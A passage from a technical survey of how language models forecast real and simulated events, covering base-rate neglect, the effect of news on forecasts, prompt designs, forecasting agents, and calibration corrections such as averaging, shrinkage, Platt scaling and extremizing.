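Real forecasting questions rarely come with a base rate. In the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, models saw only the question and had to beat a baseline of always forecasting the overall share of Yes outcomes. The table gives the full results, which cover about 1,500 questions that resolved after the middle of 2025.

| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the constant forecast |
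|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

The two Qwen models date from 2024 and are small, with 32 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller one would have done better by ignoring the questions and always answering with the overall share. Newer versions of Claude were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1. None of these models is still current.

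Scores also differed a lot by subject. The Claude models scored between 0.123 and 0.166 on weather questions but between 0.195 and 0.208 on sports. The study compares models only with the overall share of Yes outcomes and gives no base rate for each category, so these scores don't show that the models understand weather better. If 15% of the weather questions resolved Yes, always saying 15% would score about as well as the best Claude models did. A model could beat the overall share just by knowing that some kinds of question usually resolve No, which is a use of base rates. Scores in small categories are also unreliable. On the same 34 geopolitics questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229.

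Simulated worlds allow a stricter test. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation up to a point, wrote a report on its state, and asked 24 models what would happen next. They then replayed the simulation 1,000 times from that point, so an event that occurred in 20 of the replays had a true probability of 2%. Two of the simulations were games: Micropolis, an open version of SimCity, and FreeCiv, in which five civilizations compete. The base rate for each question came from similar questions about other cities or games.

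| | Micropolis | FreeCiv |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events: average true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Rare events: average forecast, lowest to highest model | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
| Rare events: models that beat the base rate | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Other uncertain events: models that beat the base rate | 17 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Every model overestimated rare events, although in Micropolis the more capable models did so less. Some overestimation is unavoidable because Lee and colleagues selected the rare events by their true probability, which depends on the full state of the simulation, while the models saw only a summary. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would on average overestimate events selected this way, because it would lack some of the information that made them unlikely. Comparing the models with the base rate is fairer, since the base rate doesn't use that information either,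 and many models did well on that comparison in Micropolis.

In FreeCiv, on events with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, the models' forecasts correlated at only 0.19 with those probabilities, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. The models had no records of other games, so they weren't ignoring a base rate they could have looked up. But the result shows how useful a count of past cases can be when a model knows a system's rules only roughly. Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, and more reasoning might have helped.

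Models may also overrate whatever event the question names. Cho and Koshiyama asked separately for the probability that something would succeed and the probability that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, but for 14 of the 16 models they added up to more, averaging 110% for GPT-5.4 and 117% for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 92%. Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100% optimism, but overrating failure raises the total just as much as overrating success, and GPT-5.4-mini's average answers were above 50% for both.

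### What news does to a forecast

News articles can give a small model more information about a question and still make its forecasts much worse. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested two small open models on 500 ForecastBench questions, 15% of which resolved Yes, with and without news articles from before the forecast date. The last column shows discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

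| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15% | 15% | 0.127 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no news | 33% | 0.159 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with news | 49% | 0.250 | 0.722 |
| Hermes 3 8B, no news | 42% | 0.192 | 0.719 |
| Hermes 3 8B, with news | 48% | 0.226 | 0.750 |

With news, both models became slightly better at telling which events would happen, but their forecasts, already far too high, rose further. For Qwen, this rise accounts for nearly all of the increase in its Brier score. The score equals the square of the gap between the average forecast and the share of Yes outcomes, plus the variance of the individual errors. News widened the gap from 18 to 34 percentage points, which added 0.083 of the total 0.091 increase.

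The average forecast was 20% when no articles passed the system's relevance filter and 46% when three to five did. The overall average was 49%, but 15% of the events happened, a gap too large to justify even if events that get more coverage are more likely. Perhaps the models treated each article as a reason to expect the event. Newspapers write about a possible merger or ban while people are discussing it, and seldom report that nothing has changed.

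Larger models respond less uniformly to news. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models from 2025 to forecast 150 questions, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets. GPT-5's Brier score improved in five of six subject areas, by between 0.01 and 0.05, and worsened by 0.03 in entertainment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got worse in four areas and better in one. With only 25 questions in each area, most of these differences could be due to chance. The scores for GPT-4.1 contain an error. The paper reports that GPT-4.1 was on the right side of 50% for 88% of geopolitics questions, so its Brier score there can't be above 0.34, but the paper gives 0.40. The scoring may have treated the model's confidence in a No as the probability of a Yes.

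Karkar and Chopra's examples show more about how news leads models astray. They name three errors:

- **Recency bias** is giving the latest news more weight than the longer record. Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model without news answered No, because the index was near a level it had struggled to pass and had few trading days left. After reading about record highs and analysts' higher targets, it answered Yes with 54% confidence, and was wrong.
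- **Rumour overweighting** is treating speculation as if it were a decision. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. The model first answered No with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the slowness of policy. It switched to Yes after reading headlines that such a rise was "likely", but no such tariff took effect in time.
- **Definition drift** is changing what the question means. A model had correctly expected applications for MATS, an academic programme, to open in March. The news search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its answer to No.

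Recency bias and rumour overweighting are failures to balance the news against past frequencies. Definition drift is a different kind of error, because the model was estimating the probability of the wrong event, and giving more weight to base rates would not have helped. All three examples come from questions the model got wrong after reading the news, so they don't show how often these errors happen.

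### Moving too little and moving too much

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested whether small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) change a forecast by the right amount when news arrives. They paired Metaculus questions with news items and, for 1,613 pairs, compared each model's change with the change in the Metaculus crowd forecast. They conclude that models often change their forecasts in the right direction but not by enough.

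The results support that conclusion only weakly. Even the best model agreed with the crowd only 35% of the time on whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay the same, about what random guessing would achieve. The models also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a move from 60% to 63%. And the crowd had seen all the news since the first forecast, while the models saw one item.

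When the researchers asked only for the direction of the change, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. That fell to 44% when it saw all the news items in order. Another model, with 7 billion parameters, wrongly predicted a rise in 221 cases where the crowd hadn't moved, and this number grew to 278 when it saw all the news. As in Lu and Zhang's test, more articles raised small models' forecasts.

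The FreeCiv test does not rely on a crowd, because the replays show how far a forecast should move. A model might forecast whether two civilizations would agree to a ceasefire, and then learn that a third had gained at least four cities. Lee and colleagues could count how often a ceasefire followed in the replays where the third civilization had made those gains. In the 185 cases where the new fact should have moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they sometimes moved it too far and sometimes not far enough, with no general tendency either way. Over all 400 cases, the forecasts were on average no more accurate after the new fact than before it.

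Larger models seem better at updating on evidence. *BayesBench* (2026) compares seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with an ideal reasoner that applies Bayes' rule to each new piece of evidence. The larger models combined the evidence better and occasionally matched the ideal reasoner's answer.

A single sentence can still change a capable model's estimate substantially. In Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios, adding a favourable rather than an unfavourable detail, such as a startup founder having ten years of industry experience rather than none, raised GPT-5.4's estimates by about 21 percentage points and Claude Sonnet's by about 26. A rise from 40% to 60% multiplies the odds by 2.25, which may be reasonable for a founder's experience. The scenarios have no real outcomes, so nobody can tell whether the models overreacted.

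But some of the changes models make to their estimates must be wrong. When Cho and Koshiyama strengthened the evidence step by step, five models' estimates moved in the wrong direction in 27% to 47% of cases. A model that does this isn't consistently giving case evidence too much or too little weight.

### Story-style prompts

If a causal story leads a model away from the base rate, asking it to write one should lower its accuracy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared two prompts that included the same news articles. One asked for a probability directly, and the other asked for a script in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the question on the day it resolves.

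The script made 11 of the 12 models less accurate. OpenAI o3's Brier score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.180 to 0.269. Only Qwen3-235B improved, from 0.192 to 0.187. Newer models have since replaced all twelve, so the size of the effect may differ now.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of causal reasoning, because the direct prompt asked for factors that could raise or lower the forecast, which calls for causal reasoning too. With the script prompt, the two Claude models became much too cautious, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. This happened even though the prompt stated that the two forecasters are never wrong, which might encourage overconfidence. The result is a good reason not to ask for forecasts in the form of fiction, but weak evidence that causal explanations make models' forecasts worse.

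### Staying too close to the present

Some models have the opposite problem and expect too little change. Lee and colleagues asked models to forecast a range of values for quantities in FreeCiv, such as the number of wonders built. The true value should exceed a model's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time, but for forecasts 150 turns ahead, it exceeded that percentile 56% of the time on average. The researchers then tested 28 models on US measles records from 1928 to 1962. For forecasts twenty weeks ahead, the actual numbers exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time.

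Past cases would have corrected the models' tendency to stay too close to the current value, though that tendency looks like giving the past too much weight. Most quantities in FreeCiv grow strongly after the point where the models' information stopped. A simple baseline that added the growth seen in other games to the current value had less than a fifth of the best model's error. A forecaster who stays near the current value can therefore neglect the base rate as badly as one who follows the headlines.

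The opposite of base-rate neglect is to keep using an old frequency after its causes have changed. Lee and colleagues' third simulation tests this with an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people. In some versions, the prompt includes a vaccine, given on day 21 to a share of the population, that cuts the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. All 23 models in this comparison did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, so they did respond to the change. They had more trouble working out the consequences, and even without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the information in the prompt.

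The vaccine test is easier than most real cases because the prompt includes exactly what changed and how strong the effect is. A forecaster reading news about a new law, for example, rarely learns which old statistics the law makes obsolete.

Models can also avoid extreme probabilities when the outcome is almost settled. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models saw both news and market prices. On questions that resolved Yes, most models gave lower probabilities than the market, and Llama 4 Scout rarely gave one near 100% even when the market price was. This comparison makes caution look worse than it is, because it leaves out questions that seemed nearly certain to resolve Yes but resolved No, where lower probabilities were more accurate. But Dominus found that ForecastBench entrants did worst against the market when its price was near 0% or 100%, which also suggests that models are too cautious.

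### One general bias or several errors

Overestimating rare events is the most consistent error in these tests, but it doesn't prove that models neglect base rates, because random error would produce the same pattern. A forecast for an event with a 1.5% chance can be too low by at most 1.5 percentage points, but it can be too high by much more. Noisy forecasts will therefore overestimate rare events on average, even if the model doesn't give stories more weight than frequencies. Noise would also lower forecasts for near-certain events. It doesn't explain why forecasts rise with the number of articles, which looks like a real bias in small models.

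Some errors come from the search results. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) tests four models on 111 prediction markets about Ukraine. With English-language news in the prompt, their forecasts about territory were biased and wrong 64% to 72% of the time. A model whose training data included the actual outcomes had the same error rate, so the errors came mainly from the articles, and replacing the model would have helped little. Adding Ukrainian military analysis reduced the bias in every model that didn't know the outcomes.

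Related models share other errors. On questions that resolved after their training data ended, the squared errors of the four Claude models that Li and colleagues tested had an average pairwise correlation of 0.75. The average correlation between Claude and Qwen models was 0.53. Averaging forecasts from several versions of Claude would therefore remove less error than averaging forecasts from the same number of less similar models.

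A model's written rationale is an unreliable guide to which error it is making. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, removed articles from the prompts of an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. In 23% of the cases where the removal strongly affected the forecast, the written reasoning didn't change to match. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the answer was mostly settled before the reasoning began. A rationale from such a model may cite a base rate that had little influence on the forecast.

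None of these experiments tested the specialized systems that matched the superforecasters in 2026, so those systems may still make smaller errors of these kinds. For weaker models, no single correction works everywhere. Lowering every forecast would have helped the small Qwen model when it read the news, but it would have hurt all 24 models on FreeCiv's mid-range questions, where their average forecasts were already too low.

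## Steering the balance with prompts, agent design and later correction

A developer who finds such errors in a model can reword the prompt, redesign the agent built around the model, or adjust its forecasts afterward. Rewording the prompt takes the least work, so it makes sense to try that first.

### Asking for a base rate in the prompt

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. It tested four models without search: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Newer models have since replaced all four. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, and the table shows how much some of the prompts changed them (a negative number is an improvement).

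| What the prompt asks for | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only a probability | – | 13.4 points |
| The number of times the event would occur in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| The historical frequency of similar events, then an adjustment for this case | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 | 17.2 points |
| Several reference classes, weighted by how informative they are | −0.004 | 13.9 points |
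| A prior, then a Bayesian update for each piece of information | +0.030 | 19.9 points |
| Five candidate answers, then a choice of the best | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

In the main analysis, only the last two prompts differed significantly from the plain request, and both made forecasts worse. But the published p-values for the base-rate prompts are too high, apparently because the researchers corrected for multiple tests twice. The prompt about 100 similar cases improved the score by 2.56 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.01, or 0.13 after one correction for 37 tests. The paper lists 0.13 as the uncorrected value and 0.77 as the corrected one. In a simpler analysis, the top two prompts both helped significantly, but that analysis treated four models' answers to the same question as independent. A small benefit from asking for base rates is therefore plausible but unproven.

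The Bayesian prompt made forecasts more spread out than the plain request did, without adding information about the outcomes. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, extra spread unrelated to the outcomes would raise the Brier score by about 0.027, which is close to the measured increase of 0.030. Step-by-step reasoning also spread the forecasts out, but it moved them towards the right answer often enough to improve the score.

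A likely reason is that the models had no news to update on. The prompt required a new probability after each piece of information, so they had to supply the information from what they had learned in training. Much of what a model has learned about a kind of event is already reflected in the base rate for that kind of event, so each update would count it again.

A second experiment added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, also long since replaced, and tested 18 longer prompts. Some combined the better prompts from the first experiment, and others came from other forecasting papers or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt writers. None helped significantly, and asking for step-by-step reasoning and then for a historical frequency made no difference.

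One prompt, written by superforecasters, worsened the Brier score by 0.023. It has the model give the odds of the event, list two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each statement is true, and then give final odds. The model doesn't have to estimate how likely the statements are, so its final odds can move towards the odds it gave when assuming they were true. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, higher than any model's overall average.

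Metaculus's standard prompt relies on the status quo and one scenario for each answer. The 2025 experiments tested prompts similar to the scenario part. Asking the model to imagine scenarios in which the event does and doesn't occur changed the Brier score by −0.007, and adding a look back from an imagined success and an imagined failure changed it by +0.004. Neither change was significant. The researchers did not test Metaculus's reminder to give the status quo extra weight, which is the part of its prompt closest to a base rate. That reminder should help with questions about sudden change, but it could hurt with questions about a quantity that usually grows, because the base rate then favours change.

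Wording seems to matter more when it prevents a model from reasoning. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared two prompts on 400 ForecastBench questions, giving the model crowd prices and base rates but no search. ForecastBench's usual template, which allows only a number, scored 65.3 on the Brier Index. A longer prompt, which asks for a base rate first and leaves room for reasons, scored 70.6. The prompts differ in many other ways, so the base-rate instruction may explain little of the improvement.

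### What bot makers report

Metaculus surveyed people who built bots for its spring 2026 tournament and compared their methods with their bots' average peer scores. The table shows some of the correlations for the roughly 40 bots that each forecast at least 100 scored questions.

| Feature of the bot | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Uses GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | +0.42 |
| Checks similar questions or markets | +0.34 |
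| Scrapes web pages | +0.33 |
| Estimates base rates explicitly and rigorously | +0.02 |
| Has a model criticize its forecasts | −0.07 |
| Considers scenarios explicitly | −0.10 |
| Aggregates several forecasts | −0.19 |
| Extremizes forecasts in code | −0.30 |

None of the 33 features that Metaculus tested was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With so few bots, the measured correlation of 0.02 for explicit base rates is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.3, so using them could still help or hurt noticeably. The result still weakens the evidence from the previous autumn, when winners were much more likely than the makers of low-ranked bots to say that they calculated base rates rigorously. The sample was also unusual, because winners had to answer the survey to collect their prizes and made up 30 of the 48 respondents in the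 tournament.

The correlation for checking similar questions is hard to interpret because the survey combined two methods. A bot could estimate a base rate by finding ten resolved questions of the same kind and counting the outcomes, or it could use the crowd's price from a live market on the same event. Either method could explain the better scores, as could the bot maker's effort, since development time had a correlation of 0.32.

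### An agent that records its belief at every step

Murphy's own system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, has the model write down and revise its view as the research proceeds. It works as follows:

1. The prompt contains the question and a starting estimate. For a market question this is the crowd price, and for a dataset question it is the base rate for questions of that type.
2. The model chooses one action, such as a web search, reading a page, or fetching a data series.
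3. After seeing the result, the model updates a short record called the *belief state*. This contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against with its sources, the questions still open, and the reason for any change.
4. The model repeats this for up to ten steps and then submits a forecast, which the program keeps between 2% and 98%.
5. The program makes five independent attempts and combines them.

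The base rates come from earlier ForecastBench questions. The rate is 99% for a swimmer keeping a world record, 23% for an increase in a count of conflict events, and 1% for a chess player's rating rising by at least 1%. The rates are crude for some sources. For example, every economic series from the US Federal Reserve's database gets the same 42% rate, whether it is an interest rate or a count of jobs.

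Murphy tested the system with Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions from two ForecastBench rounds in autumn 2025. He compared it with three systems that had entered those rounds and with a baseline that submits the crowd price or the base rate without using a language model. The table gives the Brier Index for each.

| System | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
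| Cassi | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.20 (first round only) | 79.5 | 61.4 | 70.5 |
| Foresight-32B (second round only) | 81.0 | 57.6 | 69.3 |
| Crowd prices and base rates, no language model | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |

Murphy's system was the only one to beat the baseline significantly overall. Its 4.5-point advantage on dataset questions is well established, but its 2.3-point advantage on market questions could be chance. Scores from different rounds are only roughly comparable. Across 12 versions of the system, the question accounted for 62% of the variation in scores and the version for 2.7%, so a developer who tests two designs on different questions will mostly measure differences between the questions.

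The comparison also gives Murphy's system an advantage, because the other entrants forecast before anyone knew the outcomes, whereas Murphy ran a backtest and could adjust the design on questions that had already resolved. Some information from after the forecast dates may also have leaked in. A second model flagged 1.5% of the search results that the agent saw in the first round, and these affected 14 of the 76 questions on which the agent searched the web.

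Part of the advantage on dataset questions comes from counting past cases in code. About a fifth of those questions came from DBnomics, a database that ForecastBench uses mostly for temperatures at French weather stations. Murphy found that the language model handled the seasonal data badly, so the system bypasses it there. To estimate the chance that a station will be warmer on a future date than it is today, a program takes every past reading from within ten days of that date in the calendar, about 270 readings over 14 years. If *k* of *n* readings were above today's temperature, the forecast is

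(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep the forecast from reaching 0% or 100%. This method scored 59.1 on the 40 DBnomics questions, while Cassi's entry scored 51.0, hardly better than always forecasting 50%.

### Does the belief state improve the balance?

To measure what the belief state adds, Murphy also ran a version without it. Both versions had the same tools and starting estimates, and this time Murphy took a plain average of the five attempts.

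| Model | Brier Index without belief state | Change with belief state | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | +2.0 to +4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | +1.1 to +3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 to 0.0 |

The two Gemini models improved almost entirely on market questions. Without the belief state, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 on those questions, worse than if it had repeated the crowd price it was given. With the belief state it scored 84.2, and the typical spread between its five attempts fell from 9 percentage points to 3. Writing down a probability at each step may stop the model from drifting away from a good starting estimate whenever a search returns something vivid. GPT-5.4's attempts did not become more consistent, and its forecasts did not improve.

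The full system's prompt includes an instruction to give a base rate before any research, but the prompt for the version without a belief state doesn't. Some of the gain in this test could therefore come from that instruction rather than from the belief state. Rerunning the second version with the instruction added would show whether it does.

Supplying the base rates in the prompt had a negligible effect on the full system, although the baseline uses nothing else for dataset questions. Base rates may still be useful to a model. The agent could fetch a series' own history, which is a better reference class than all economic series together.

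One of Murphy's examples shows the agent weighing a base rate against causes. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025 (it did not), after President Trump had ordered the change. In one of the five attempts, the model cited a base rate below 1% for successful renaming attempts and lowered its forecast to 5%. It then read that Google Maps had adopted the name and raised the forecast to 65%, multiplying the odds by 35. It stayed at 65% for seven more steps and lowered the forecast to 28% only at submission, when it connected two facts it had already noticed, that WorldAtlas uses fixed images and that someone has to redraw them by hand.

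When the model jumped to 65%, it treated Google's decision as strong evidence about a different company with a different way of making maps. It corrected itself by finding the mechanism, not by going back to the base rate. It missed the mechanism in the other four attempts, and the average forecast was 57%.

### Why multiplying likelihood ratios did worse

Despite its name, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster doesn't calculate with Bayes' rule. The model reads the evidence and writes a new probability. Murphy also tested an explicit calculation on 80 of the questions, using the same search results in the same order. It adds up the evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where multiplying by a likelihood ratio becomes adding its logarithm:

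final log-odds = starting log-odds + α × Σ ln(likelihood ratio)

The factor α reduces the weight of every piece of evidence, because successive searches often return overlapping information.

Asking a model for the likelihood ratio directly gave inflated numbers that were often in the wrong direction. Murphy therefore had Gemini 3 Flash rate from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the answer were Yes, and in a separate call how typical they would be if it were No. The program added 0.5 to each rating and divided the Yes figure by the No figure. For example, ratings of 8 for Yes and 4 for No give 8.5/4.5, or about 1.9.

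The best version of the explicit method scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, well below the 70.4 for the model's own running forecasts, even though Murphy gave it an advantage by choosing α on the same 80 questions used to score it. Ignoring the evidence and keeping the starting estimate would have scored 63.1.

The rating scale is probably one reason. The largest ratio it can produce is 10.5/0.5, or 21, and the best version had an α of 0.35, so no single search could multiply the odds by more than 2.9. That limit would apply even to an announced resignation date, which might deserve a ratio of 600. Raising α would give strong evidence more weight, but it would also magnify the noise in every weak rating. In the simplest version, which rated each search result without regard to earlier ones, the best α was 0.05, which gives the evidence almost no weight.

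Murphy's result is evidence against these ratings, not against Bayes' rule. Shao and colleagues found that strong models combine evidence almost perfectly when the prompt states how reliable it is, so the difficult part is estimating the ratios. The likelihoods also came from Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model than the Gemini 3.1 Pro that normally runs the agent, so a stronger model might narrow the gap.

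### Building a map of causes

Other researchers have tried to improve causal reasoning by having a model build an explicit network of causes. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to extract facts from articles, along with links of the form "A causes B", "A enables B" or "A prevents B", each with a strength between 0 and 1. For a given question, the program finds chains of links that lead to the event or to its opposite. It scores each chain by multiplying the strengths of its links and discounting old evidence, more steeply the further that evidence is from the event.

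The program then removes any chain that shares too many links with a stronger chain pointing the same way, which is a direct attempt to prevent double counting. It combines the remaining chains on each side as if each were an independent route to the outcome. Suppose that two chains with strengths of 0.5 and 0.3 lead to the finance minister's departure, and one with a strength of 0.2 leads to her staying. The score for departure is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, and the score for staying is 0.2. The program converts the two scores into odds:

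(1 + 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) ÷ (1 + 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 3.14

That is a probability of 76%. If a near-copy of the stronger chain had slipped through, the result would have been 87%.

This calculation doesn't use a base rate. With no chains, or equally strong ones on both sides, it gives 50%, however rare the event is. Raising the minister's starting probability from 4.8% to 76% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 62, and nothing in the three chains suggests one that high. Past frequencies can only enter at the last step, which blends the causal estimate with a forecast from the language model. The causal estimate gets more weight when there are many strong chains and they point in both directions.

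Liu and colleagues report that, on their four main sets of questions, CHAIN lowered the average Brier score from 0.244 to 0.179 for DeepSeek-V3, from 0.254 to 0.185 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 0.269 to 0.188 for GPT-4o-mini. These are old models, and without CHAIN they did about as well as always saying 50%. The gains were smaller on four other sets, where Gemini 2.0 Flash's score, for example, fell from 0.242 to 0.217.

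The tests don't show that the causal links produced the gains. Liu and colleagues separately removed the discount for age and distance, the method of combining chains, and the variable blending. Each removal made the Brier score worse, by 0.0003 to 0.043, but every version still used the causal network. The prompt for the language model's own forecast also includes causal chains, with summaries of the articles and a list of contradictions between them. A cleaner test would keep the articles and the blending rule but scramble the links between causes and effects. If the forecasts stayed as good, the benefit would come from organizing the articles' content well.

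A network of causes also needs to be accurate. Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, tested how well models find causal links between events in the news. They gave four copies of a model different specialities: the order of events, shared participants, preconditions and common sense. The copies discussed the links for up to three rounds, and another copy then made the final list of links.

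With GPT-4o, discussion among copies with different specialities raised accuracy, averaged over causal and non-causal pairs, from 71% for a single prompt to 79%. Copies without specialities reached 75%, so both the discussion and the division of labour seem to help. But if each link in a causal chain has a 79% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all three links in a three-link chain will be right only about half the time.

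Koupaee and colleagues report that reasoning over these networks predicted events significantly better than GPT-4 did when given a few examples, and was competitive with the best existing systems on a forecasting task. Their accuracy tests separate the effects of discussion and specialization on the network, but don't show how much of the improvement in forecasts comes from the network itself rather than from the many extra model calls needed to build it.

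### Averaging attempts and pulling them towards the base rate

After the model answers, a program can adjust its forecast. Averaging several attempts is the safest adjustment because it cancels some of their random error. In Murphy's tests, scores rose with the number of attempts, up to five. Running five attempts on each of the 400 questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $250, or roughly 60 cents a question.

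Averaging log-odds did slightly better than averaging probabilities. If five attempts give 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 40%, their plain average is 13% and the log-odds average is 10%, because the four low forecasts are further from 50% in log-odds. Averaging log-odds also reduces the effect of failed attempts. If four attempts give 95% and one crashes and defaults to 50%, the plain average is 86% and the log-odds average is 91%.

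Averaging doesn't remove an error that the attempts share, such as overreacting to the same headline. In the WorldAtlas case, the other attempts outweighed the one that found the decisive fact. Having another model read the reasoning from all the attempts should help in such cases, but when Murphy tried this in preliminary tests, using a method from the AIA Forecaster system, it did worse than a simple average. The negative correlation in the Metaculus survey is too weak to count against averaging.

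A program can also use shrinkage to pull the average towards a starting estimate, pulling harder when the attempts disagree. In log-odds, the formula is

final = *w* × average of the attempts + (1 − *w*) × starting estimate

If the attempts average 20% for the finance minister and the base rate is 4.8%, the final forecast with *w* = 0.7 is 13%. Murphy fitted the amount of shrinkage to past questions and found that the best amount was zero.

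That makes sense if the model has already used the starting estimate. If each attempt began at 4.8% and moved to 20% because of the evidence, shrinking the result towards 4.8% counts the base rate twice. Shrinkage is better suited to a harness that runs its attempts without the base rate. When no base rate is available, Murphy's formula shrinks towards 50%, which makes forecasts of rare events worse if they were already too high.

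### Platt scaling and corrections for each source

*Platt scaling* corrects forecasts by comparing earlier ones with their outcomes. It fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, and applies them to every new forecast:

corrected log-odds = *a* × original log-odds + *b*

If *a* is below 1, forecasts move towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. If *b* is negative, all forecasts move towards No. The middle column below shows the effect of *a* = 0.7 and *b* = −0.3. The last column shows *extremizing* (*a* = 1.5, *b* = 0), which pushes forecasts away from 50%.

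| Original forecast | Platt scaling | Extremizing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 14% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 43% | 50% |
| 90% | 78% | 96% |

The first row shows that a correction can make forecasts of rare events worse. A correction that suits a model's overconfident 90% forecasts also raises its 2% forecasts to more than 4%, even if the 2% forecasts were accurate.

The evidence for Platt scaling is mixed. Murphy found no significant overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, an open model, Platt scaling added 0.7 points to the Brier Index when the prompt included crowd prices and 1.5 points when it didn't. Crowd prices are already fairly well calibrated, so a model that starts from them needs less correction.

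In Liu and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling worsened DeepSeek-V3's average Brier score from 0.244 to 0.270. *Temperature scaling*, which fits only *a* and leaves *b* at zero, improved the original score to 0.233. A two-number correction should rarely worsen scores that much if it is fitted to enough similar questions, so the questions used for fitting were probably too few or too different. The second number, *b*, is especially sensitive to this because it reflects how often the earlier questions resolved Yes, and it misleads when the new ones resolve Yes more or less often.

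One remedy is to correct each source of questions separately. Murphy adds an extra number to *b* for each of ForecastBench's nine sources, because the model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics. With Kimi K2.5, this raised the gains to 1.0 and 1.8 points. But some sources have few questions. None of the ten from the RAND Forecasting Initiative resolved Yes, so a correction fitted freely to them would push every forecast for that source towards 0%. Murphy therefore penalizes large corrections, which is another form of shrinkage. His tests may still overstate the gains, because the questions used for fitting could include a test question with a different resolution date.

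Corrections of this kind cannot fix how a model balanced base rates against causes on a particular question. Suppose a model gives 20% to two Polymarket questions, one because it gave too much weight to a rumour and the other because it overlooked a new law. The first forecast should go down and the second should go up, but Platt scaling moves both to the same number.

### When to extremize

Extremizing, which means pushing an average forecast further from 50%, makes sense when forecasters have different information. If five people each say 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence supports more than 70%. Five attempts by the same model mostly rely on the same articles and the same memory, so their agreement is much weaker evidence, and extremizing their average would count the shared evidence several times.

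Some models are too cautious when an outcome is almost settled, which is a reason to extremize those forecasts. But in the survey, bots that extremized tended to score lower. The correlation (−0.30, p = 0.055 before correction) could easily be chance, and developers may extremize because their bots were doing badly. Extremizing is still risky in tournaments that use the log score. If a program changes a 2% forecast to 0.3% and the event happens, the penalty rises from 3.9 to 5.8.

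A developer can find out whether a model is too cautious or too bold by fitting *a* to a few hundred of its resolved forecasts. The forecasts should be extremized if *a* is above 1 and made less extreme if it is below 1. The developer needs to refit *a* whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes.

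## Training a model to weigh both kinds of evidence

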